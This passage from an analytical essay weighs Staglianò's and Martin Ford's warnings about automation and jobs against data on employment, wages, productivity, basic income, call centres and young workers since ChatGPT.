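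An earlier break would be awkward for Staglianò, because it would mean that the gap between productivity and employment could widen for twenty years while American payrolls grew from about 90 million jobs in 1980 to about 132 million in 2000. Some of the gap also comes from steady but different growth rates. If productivity grows by 2% a year and employment by 1%, two lines that both start at 100 stand at 269 and 164 after fifty years, although neither growth rate has changed. This does not explain why employment stopped growing after 2000, which was new and needed an explanation.

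The choice of dates made the stagnation look worse, because 2000 was the peak of a boom and 2011 came soon after the worst recession since the 1930s. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reported that the share of working-age people with jobs had dropped by more than five percentage points in the recession and had barely recovered. Brynjolfsson replied in 2015 that job growth had been anaemic throughout the 2000s, even while the economy was expanding. The measure of employment matters too. The chart in *Before blaming the robots* (2014) counts full-time equivalents in the private sector, so when two people move from full-time to half-time work, the total falls by one even though both still have jobs.

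Brynjolfsson cites an estimate by Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that competition from China accounted for about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment. He and McAfee regarded offshoring as a stage on the way to automation, because they expected machines to eventually undercut Chinese workers as well. Even if they are right, the jobs that had already moved to China were lost to offshoring rather than automation.

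Slow productivity growth is the hardest fact to reconcile with the theory. If machines were replacing people quickly, output per remaining worker should have risen sharply. In 2012 Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that productivity growth had stayed strong in most years since the 1990s. By 2015 Brynjolfsson acknowledged that it had fallen back to its pre-1996 rate by the mid-2000s and stayed fairly low. He blamed the recession and the omission of free products such as Wikipedia from GDP, but above all the time businesses take to learn to use new technology. Productivity had also grown slowly from 1906 to 1928, while factories were learning to use electricity, and had risen rapidly later.

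The comparison with electricity is a good reason to expect faster growth. But it weakens the account of the past, because a technology that firms had not yet learned to use is unlikely to have caused a decade without new jobs.

In the Osservatorio sui Conti Pubblici Italiani's *I robot ci rubano il lavoro?* (2018), Tortuga, a think tank of Italian economics students, compared robot use and unemployment in six countries. South Korea had 631 industrial robots per 10,000 employees and 4% unemployment, while Italy had 185 robots per 10,000 and 11% unemployment. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only six countries at one moment, and it measures industrial robots rather than the web software that worried Staglianò, but it rules out any simple link between robots and unemployment. Tortuga also cites evidence that supports Staglianò. From 1993 to 2010, the share of middle-paid jobs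 in Italy shrank while the shares of low-paid and high-paid jobs grew.

### "What theft?"

By the autumn of 2017 American unemployment was close to 4%. In the prologue to *Lavoretti* ("Odd jobs"), Staglianò puts his audiences' objection about full employment as a question: what theft are you talking about? He also adds a reply to the older objection about past machines, citing the economic historian Gregory Clark, according to whom wages fell after 1770 and took sixty or seventy years to start growing again. Clark's point, like Frey's argument about the Industrial Revolution, does not depend on a fall in employment.

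The subject of *Lavoretti* suggests a similar answer on full employment, that people have jobs but cannot live on them. A school class that read the book and spoke to Staglianò online said he starts by asking why a normal salary is suddenly not enough. The causes they list include Reagan's defeat of the air traffic controllers, Thatcher's war on the unions, offshoring, insecure contracts and automation, though automation is no longer the main cause. Codeluppi (2018), in *Lavoretti. Perché la share economy ci rende più poveri*, also describes the book's theme as badly paid work with hardly any protection.

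Staglianò had thus moved much of his case from the number of jobs to their quality. The new position is easier to defend because low unemployment cannot refute it. It also depends much less on automation, since weak unions and insecure contracts can hold down pay on their own.

In the later *Piattaforme di lavoro (e di lotta)*, Staglianò (2024) writes about people who find work through apps, such as Uber drivers and food couriers, and worries about piecework, missing pension contributions and sham self-employment. Uber takes 25% of each fare, while the driver pays for the car and risks waiting hours without a passenger. According to a report he cites, only 4% of drivers still drive for Uber a year after starting.

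In this story, the driver remains and the app takes over some of a manager's tasks, such as assigning work. Passengers do the rest of the supervising, unpaid, when they rate the driver. This account fits the slow productivity growth of the 2010s better than *Al posto tuo* does. The earlier book's back cover warned that cheap machines make people look expensive, but a firm that can hire people cheaply, by the ride, also has less reason to buy machines.

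### The curves since 2011

As a claim about the number of jobs, the Great Decoupling applied to one bad decade, after which American employment recovered. Payrolls stood at about 132 million in both 2000 and 2011, the flat line Staglianò described, and then rose to almost 160 million by 2025. An ageing population holds down the share of all adults who work, so people aged 25 to 54 give a fairer comparison. Nearly 82% of them had jobs in 2000, about 75% in 2011 and almost 81% in 2024.

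Typical incomes also recovered, though less steadily. In 2015 Brynjolfsson could say that the median American household earned less than in 1998. By 2019 it earned clearly more, but the Census Bureau's figure for 2024, about $83,700, was barely higher than the 2019 figure after inflation.

Labour's share of income did not recover. Scientific American's *Will Automation Take Our Jobs?*, written when *The Second Machine Age* was new, reported that employees' compensation had fallen from around 47% to 43% of GDP while after-tax profits had risen from around 5% to 11%. By a different measure, covering nonfarm businesses, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share at about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The shift in income away from labour is therefore the part of the Great Decoupling that has lasted, whereas Staglianò had based his argument on the part about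 jobs.

Productivity grew by little more than 1% a year in the 2010s and by more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025. In McKinsey's *Technology alone is never enough for true productivity*, Brynjolfsson says he learned from the computers of the 1980s that firms must also change their processes and retrain their staff. He and two colleagues call the resulting pattern a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips while firms pay for this reorganisation and rises once it is complete. In early 2026 he argued in the *Financial Times* that the rise had begun.

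American employers added fewer than 200,000 jobs in 2025, so productivity was again rising while employment hardly moved. One year is too short to establish a second decoupling, and lower immigration also reduced the supply of workers. But Bonfiglioli (2025) reports in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro* that AI adoption had already slowed employment growth in the United States. The effect fell mainly on workers without degrees and on traditional sectors, while people with technical skills gained. This is closer to the skill bias that Brynjolfsson and McAfee described than to the threat to lawyers and professors that Staglianò described.

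The professions look less secure in terms of job quality. MIT Sloan (2026) reports research by Osterman that classes 35% of the American workforce as "disposable", meaning contractors, freelancers and employees whom a company keeps apart from its core operations. This group includes nurses and lawyers as well as drivers. Staglianò warned in 2024 that platforms could one day supply doctors and lawyers the way they supply rides, but Osterman attributes disposable work to employers who want to avoid the obligations of permanent hiring.

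Italian productivity has barely grown since the late 1990s, so employment had little productivity growth to lag behind. About 22.5 million Italians had jobs when *Al posto tuo* appeared, and in May 2025 the former labour minister Cesare Damiano told Business24 (2025) that the number had passed 24 million, a record. He added that one should look at the quality of the work as well as the quantity. According to the OECD, Italian real wages in early 2025 were still 7.5% below their level of four years earlier, and a chapter in *Lavoro e salari in Italia*, edited by Evangelista and Pacelli, describes their fall as a long-term decline. Italian workers did become poorer in the decade after Staglianò's warning, but over the same period the country added jobs and automated too little to raise its productivity.

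## A future without jobs: Martin Ford and the replacement of office work

Brynjolfsson and McAfee hoped that people would learn to work alongside the machines, but Martin Ford doubted that most of them would get the chance. In *Rise of the Robots*, Ford (2015) argued that software would reduce the need for workers throughout the economy, including graduates, and that businesses would then run short of customers.

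### From tools to workers

Ford starts with the decades after the Second World War, when better machines made American workers more productive, their wages rose as a result, and their spending gave other people work. He thinks economists mistook these good years for normal, much as settlers in Australia built farms during a wet spell and later had to abandon them. By his figures, a typical production worker earned about 13% less in 2013 than in 1973, after inflation, although productivity had risen by 107%.

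Ford argues that machines are turning from tools into workers. A bulldozer that needs a driver makes the driver more valuable, but one that steers itself competes with the driver, and its extra output gives workers no grounds to ask for a raise.

Machine learning extends this competition to educated people. Ford prefers the word "predictable" to the economists' "routine", and his test is whether someone else could learn your job by studying a detailed record of everything you have done in it. If so, an algorithm may one day learn it from the same record, and employers are constantly collecting such records. Radiologists train for at least thirteen years after high school, but Ford found it easy to imagine machines doing nearly all their work. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, had rated most graduates' jobs as low-risk.

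In the past, displaced workers could move to an industry that machines had not yet reached. Ford expects this option to disappear, because information technology affects every industry at once and new industries use it from the start. Google and Facebook, for example, grew enormous with few employees. He also doubts that education will help much. The Los Angeles Times review *‘Rise of the Robots’ and the threat of a jobless future* (2015) quotes his argument that the skills ladder is really a pyramid, with "only so much room at the top".

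Fewer jobs also mean fewer customers, because people without wages cannot buy what the machines make. "The problem is that your job and income are packaged together," Ford says in the World Economic Forum's *The radical solution to robots taking our jobs* (2015).

This step is weaker than it looks, because the wages that firms save become profits, which owners partly spend. In an invented example, an economy has an income of 100. Workers receive 60 and spend 95% of it, while owners receive 40 and spend 60%, so total consumer spending is 57 + 24 = 81. If machines shift 10 from wages to profits, each group receives 50 and spending falls to 47.5 + 30 = 77.5. The shortfall of 3.5 is about a third of the lost wages, and investment, exports or public spending could fill it. Ford warns that the richest 5% of American households already account for nearly 40% of consumer spending. That is alarming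 as a measure of inequality, but it also suggests that an economy can continue for some time with mostly rich customers.

The economist Robin Hanson was unpersuaded for a different reason. In *Robin Hanson Reviews Rise of the Robots*, he remarks that Ford does not even expect machines with human-level intelligence soon, and thinks "dumb robots specialized for particular jobs" are reason enough to panic. According to the review's subtitle, Ford sees omens of catastrophe in technology demonstrations.

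### What Staglianò shares with Ford

Like Ford, Staglianò describes workers moving from farms to factories and then to services, and thinks the next move may fail. Both cite Watson, name lawyers and journalists among the threatened, and attribute the change to machine learning combined with huge amounts of data. But Staglianò does not name Ford in the prologue to either book, or in the passages that Ciccarelli and Gosetti quote from *Al posto tuo*. The similarity is only weak evidence that he drew on Ford, since Brynjolfsson and McAfee had already used several of the same examples.

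Ford worries that people without wages will stop buying, whereas Staglianò worries about what they will do all day. He takes his picture of a jobless future from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which a supercomputer makes the decisions, engineers serve it, and everyone else, as he describes it, stays at home watching television. He comes closer to Ford in a passage of *Lavoretti* that Gosetti quotes in *Guardare “dentro” il lavoro*. There he says that platforms' miserable pay damages workers' spending power, and that missing contributions and avoided taxes push the welfare state towards breaking point.

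Staglianò is as gloomy as Ford about the machines themselves. "They are coming. They are among us," he writes, and he tells Italians who take comfort in their country's slowness that the delay will keep getting shorter. He is more hopeful about the outcome. He argues that we will end up under the rubble only if we keep treating technological progress as unquestionable, inevitable and ungovernable. The abstract of his talk at the Festival della Mente also calls the outcome "not inevitable", provided that "we take some radical countermeasures".

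These views are compatible, because a government may be unable to stop software from reading contracts but still be able to decide who gets the money that the software saves. In *Rise of the robots*, a review of Ford for *Labor History*, Virgillito (2017) asks whether an elite that owns the machines might rule over everyone else in a kind of "techno-feudalism". In *Lavoretti*, Staglianò similarly calls the commission that platforms take from their workers neo-feudal. But his call for politics in the prologue to *Al posto tuo* includes no policy that readers could assess.

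### Who would pay for a basic income

Ford writes that the most effective solution to job losses is probably "some form of basic income guarantee", as quoted in the Citizen's Income Trust's *Martin Ford, Rise of the Robots*. It would give people without jobs money to spend, and it might encourage more of them to start a business, since they would have something to fall back on. According to Barker's reading notes on the book, *Rise of the Robots*, Ford claims that $10,000 a year would effectively pay for itself through growth and extra tax revenue.

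That is hard to believe. Paying $10,000 a year to each of roughly 250 million American adults would cost $2.5 trillion, about two thirds of federal spending in 2015. Savings on existing benefits would reduce the bill, but covering the rest would take extraordinary growth.

Staglianò describes several versions of basic income in *Al posto tuo* and is wary of the Californian one. "The idea is popular, as long as Silicon Valley doesn't pay the bill," he writes in a passage that Ciccarelli quotes. He adds that in the libertarian version, the government would abolish every form of federal aid and distribute the money as cheques. Someone whose $15,000 in benefits was replaced by a $10,000 payment would lose $5,000, while the companies whose machines had replaced workers would pay nothing extra.

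Staglianò's slides suggest why he expected the companies to avoid paying. They show a French tax bill of €69,168 for 2015, almost certainly Airbnb's, which the French press reported the following year. In *Lavoretti* he cites Elon Musk's fear that artificial intelligence will force governments to provide a basic income to prevent civil war, and Bill Gates's proposal to tax the robots that replace people. He cites both mainly as evidence that the alarm is respectable. Gates's tax would at least answer his question about who would pay, though officials would have to decide whether a ticket machine or a spreadsheet counts as a robot.

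Ciccarelli thought in 2016 that no politician in power would accept a basic income, and that Italy would remain without even a minimum income for the poor. He was wrong on the second point from 2019 to 2023, when Italy had a *reddito di cittadinanza* ("citizenship income"). Giorgia Meloni's government abolished it at the end of 2023 and replaced it with a narrower benefit. Despite its name, it was not a basic income, because it went only to poor households and required many recipients to look for work. Italian newspapers often blurred the difference between a minimum income and a basic income. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *I robot distruggeranno il lavoro, quindi serve il reddito minimo garantito* (2017), an interview with Ford, calls his proposal a guaranteed minimum income in the headline and then describes it as universal.

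### The objection from history

Ford opens his book with the best-known joke against his own position. An official in a developing Asian country showed Milton Friedman a building site where men were digging with shovels, and explained that the project was meant to create jobs. Friedman asked why the men weren't using spoons. Economists call the official's mistake the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. The reviewer for the Citizen's Income Trust wonders whether Ford makes the same mistake.

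Staglianò's two replies in *Lavoretti* are the novelty of machine learning and the slow recovery of wages after 1770.

The first is right about the technology, though his example needs correcting. Google had trained its translation software on official United Nations and European Union documents since the 2000s. The sudden improvement came in late 2016, when it switched to neural networks, so the new method mattered more than the extra pages. But steam and electricity were also new, and both spread through the whole economy. To show that this time is different, Staglianò would have to show that machines will also take the *new* tasks before people can make a living from them. Ford's remark that new industries start out automated offers some support for this. A machine that can learn almost any task from examples would strengthen the argument much more than anything available in 2016 did.

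The second reply relies on Gregory Clark, an odd choice because his published wage series is among the more optimistic ones for the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen wrote the paper *Pessimism Preserved* partly to dispute it. Allen's figures support Staglianò better. Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Wages stagnated rather than fell, and machines were not the only cause, since Britain fought long wars with France and England's population roughly doubled. The figures support Frey's point about how long workers may have to wait, but not the prediction of a future without jobs.

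Ciccarelli criticises the prediction from the opposite side. He expects poor jobs, including online piecework, unpaid tasks done in the hope of a later reward, and a growing number of pointless posts monitoring and certifying what others do. He also expects fewer nurses, engineers, translators and programmers, earning less. Staglianò had allowed for some of this. Ciccarelli quotes him as saying that automation at best lowers office workers' wages and at worst takes their jobs, and that in intellectual professions low pay or none "is no longer taboo". They disagree mostly about which of these outcomes will be the usual one.

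### Watson, the software journalist and the switchboard

In the prologue to *Al posto tuo*, Staglianò predicted that Watson would reach Italian hospital wards and Narrative Science would reach Italian newsrooms after a short delay, but neither arrived as he described.

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained Watson to recommend cancer treatments. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, some of its recommendations were unsafe and incorrect, and its training had relied on a small number of hypothetical patients. When IBM agreed to sell much of its health business in 2022, no hospital had replaced its oncologists with Watson. The radiologists Ford wrote about have also done well so far, although software now reads many kinds of scan accurately. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

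Narrative Science's software turned tables of figures into prose, which suited match reports and company results. The Associated Press began using a rival program in 2014 and went from about 300 earnings stories a quarter to more than 3,000. It said no journalist had lost a job as a result. Narrative Science moved into writing reports for businesses, and Salesforce bought it in 2021.

American newspapers lost more than half of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, mainly because advertising had moved to Google and Facebook. In his subtitle, Staglianò blames both the web and robots for job losses, but in his own profession the web was the main cause. Software that could write an ordinary news story came later, with generative AI.

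His third example, the algorithm that answers a call centre's telephones, has proved the most accurate prediction. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs put worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which are a likely but unproven cause. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay, which is close to what Ciccarelli expected.

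Yet the Philippine industry association says that its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in November 2026. The association has an interest in sounding confident, and its figure covers more than telephone work. But a poorer country might gain from AI for a time. Ford suggested in a 2015 interview with National Geographic that a bright but inexperienced worker in India or China, equipped with AI tools, could compete with a much more experienced American. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond later studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. With an AI assistant, the agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners improved most. Whether the employer then needs fewer agents depends on how many more customers it wins.

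### Young workers since ChatGPT

In the United States, employers seem to have hired fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI, even though AI may help beginners most.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared changes in employment since late 2022 across age groups, controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Passerini and Seghezzi point out that the decline occurred where AI mostly automates tasks, but not where it mostly helps people do them.

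The 13% decline compares two groups of occupations, so it does not mean that one young worker in eight lost a job. If employment falls by 8% in one group and rises by 6% in the other, the ratio is 0.92 / 1.06, or about 0.87, a relative decline of 13%. The decline may also have causes other than AI. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and adjusting for each firm does not remove the effect of a cut that falls only on its junior programmers.

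Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, reached a compatible result in 2026. Passerini and Seghezzi report that the two economists found entry-level opportunities in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 14% since ChatGPT appeared, though firms were using AI for far less than it could do. The economists found no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Passerini and Seghezzi add that demand for entry-level staff seems to be growing in Italy.

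Other researchers have found almost no effect of AI on jobs or pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In 2025 they reported that chatbots had saved users about 3% of their time, and that any average effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 1%. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology.

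Both sets of findings can be true. If a firm keeps its staff but stops recruiting, averages for people in work hardly change. The union official's account of Termini fits this pattern. In offices, a halt in recruiting may eventually hurt employers too, because beginners may not get the experience they need to become experts. Passerini and Seghezzi call this risk the "apprenticeship bottleneck".

The age of this evidence matters more than usual because AI agents have improved quickly. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and the first payroll results stop in mid-2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent reached that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3%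 for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The studies that found little effect describe the labour market before AI could complete many whole projects, so they offer little reassurance about what comes next.

The index measures what AI can do on well-defined projects, not how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers. Employment can change slowly even in occupations that seem well suited to chatbots, as the 5.3% fall in call centres shows. The timing also makes it harder to blame AI for the whole decline among young Americans, since most of it came while agents were still failing at nearly every complete project. Employers may have cut junior posts because AI could do some of the tasks, because they expected it to do more soon, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

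### Staglianò interviews Kurzweil

The arguments of *Al posto tuo* and *Rise of the Robots* did not depend on machines as intelligent as people, but by the end of 2024 Staglianò was taking that possibility more seriously. In *Today Everyone Talks About AI, I encountered it 60 years ago*, Staglianò (2024) interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil for *il Venerdì* about the singularity, the moment when AI that keeps improving itself surpasses human intelligence. He told Kurzweil that he used to shrug when anyone proposed a date for it, but that the "formidable acceleration" of generative AI had made him reconsider. Kurzweil repeated his long-standing dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

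Kurzweil expected large job losses in transport, manufacturing and customer service, and advised against starting a career in programming. But he noted that although farming's share of American workers fell from more than 80% in the early nineteenth century to less than 1.4% in 2023, the workforce grew from 38% of the population in 1900 to over 49%. Staglianò asked about the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu's view that people can decide whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. Kurzweil replied that AI would amplify human abilities, but did not say who would decide.

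Staglianò also asked whether a basic income was the solution. Kurzweil answered that AI would make clothing, housing, food and energy so cheap that by the early 2030s a family could meet its basic needs fairly easily. Staglianò objected that fast fashion had been around for years and had not reduced inequality at all. Kurzweil replied that hunter-gatherers would not have believed in a supermarket, and acknowledged that a universal basic income could provide a safety net in the 2030s.
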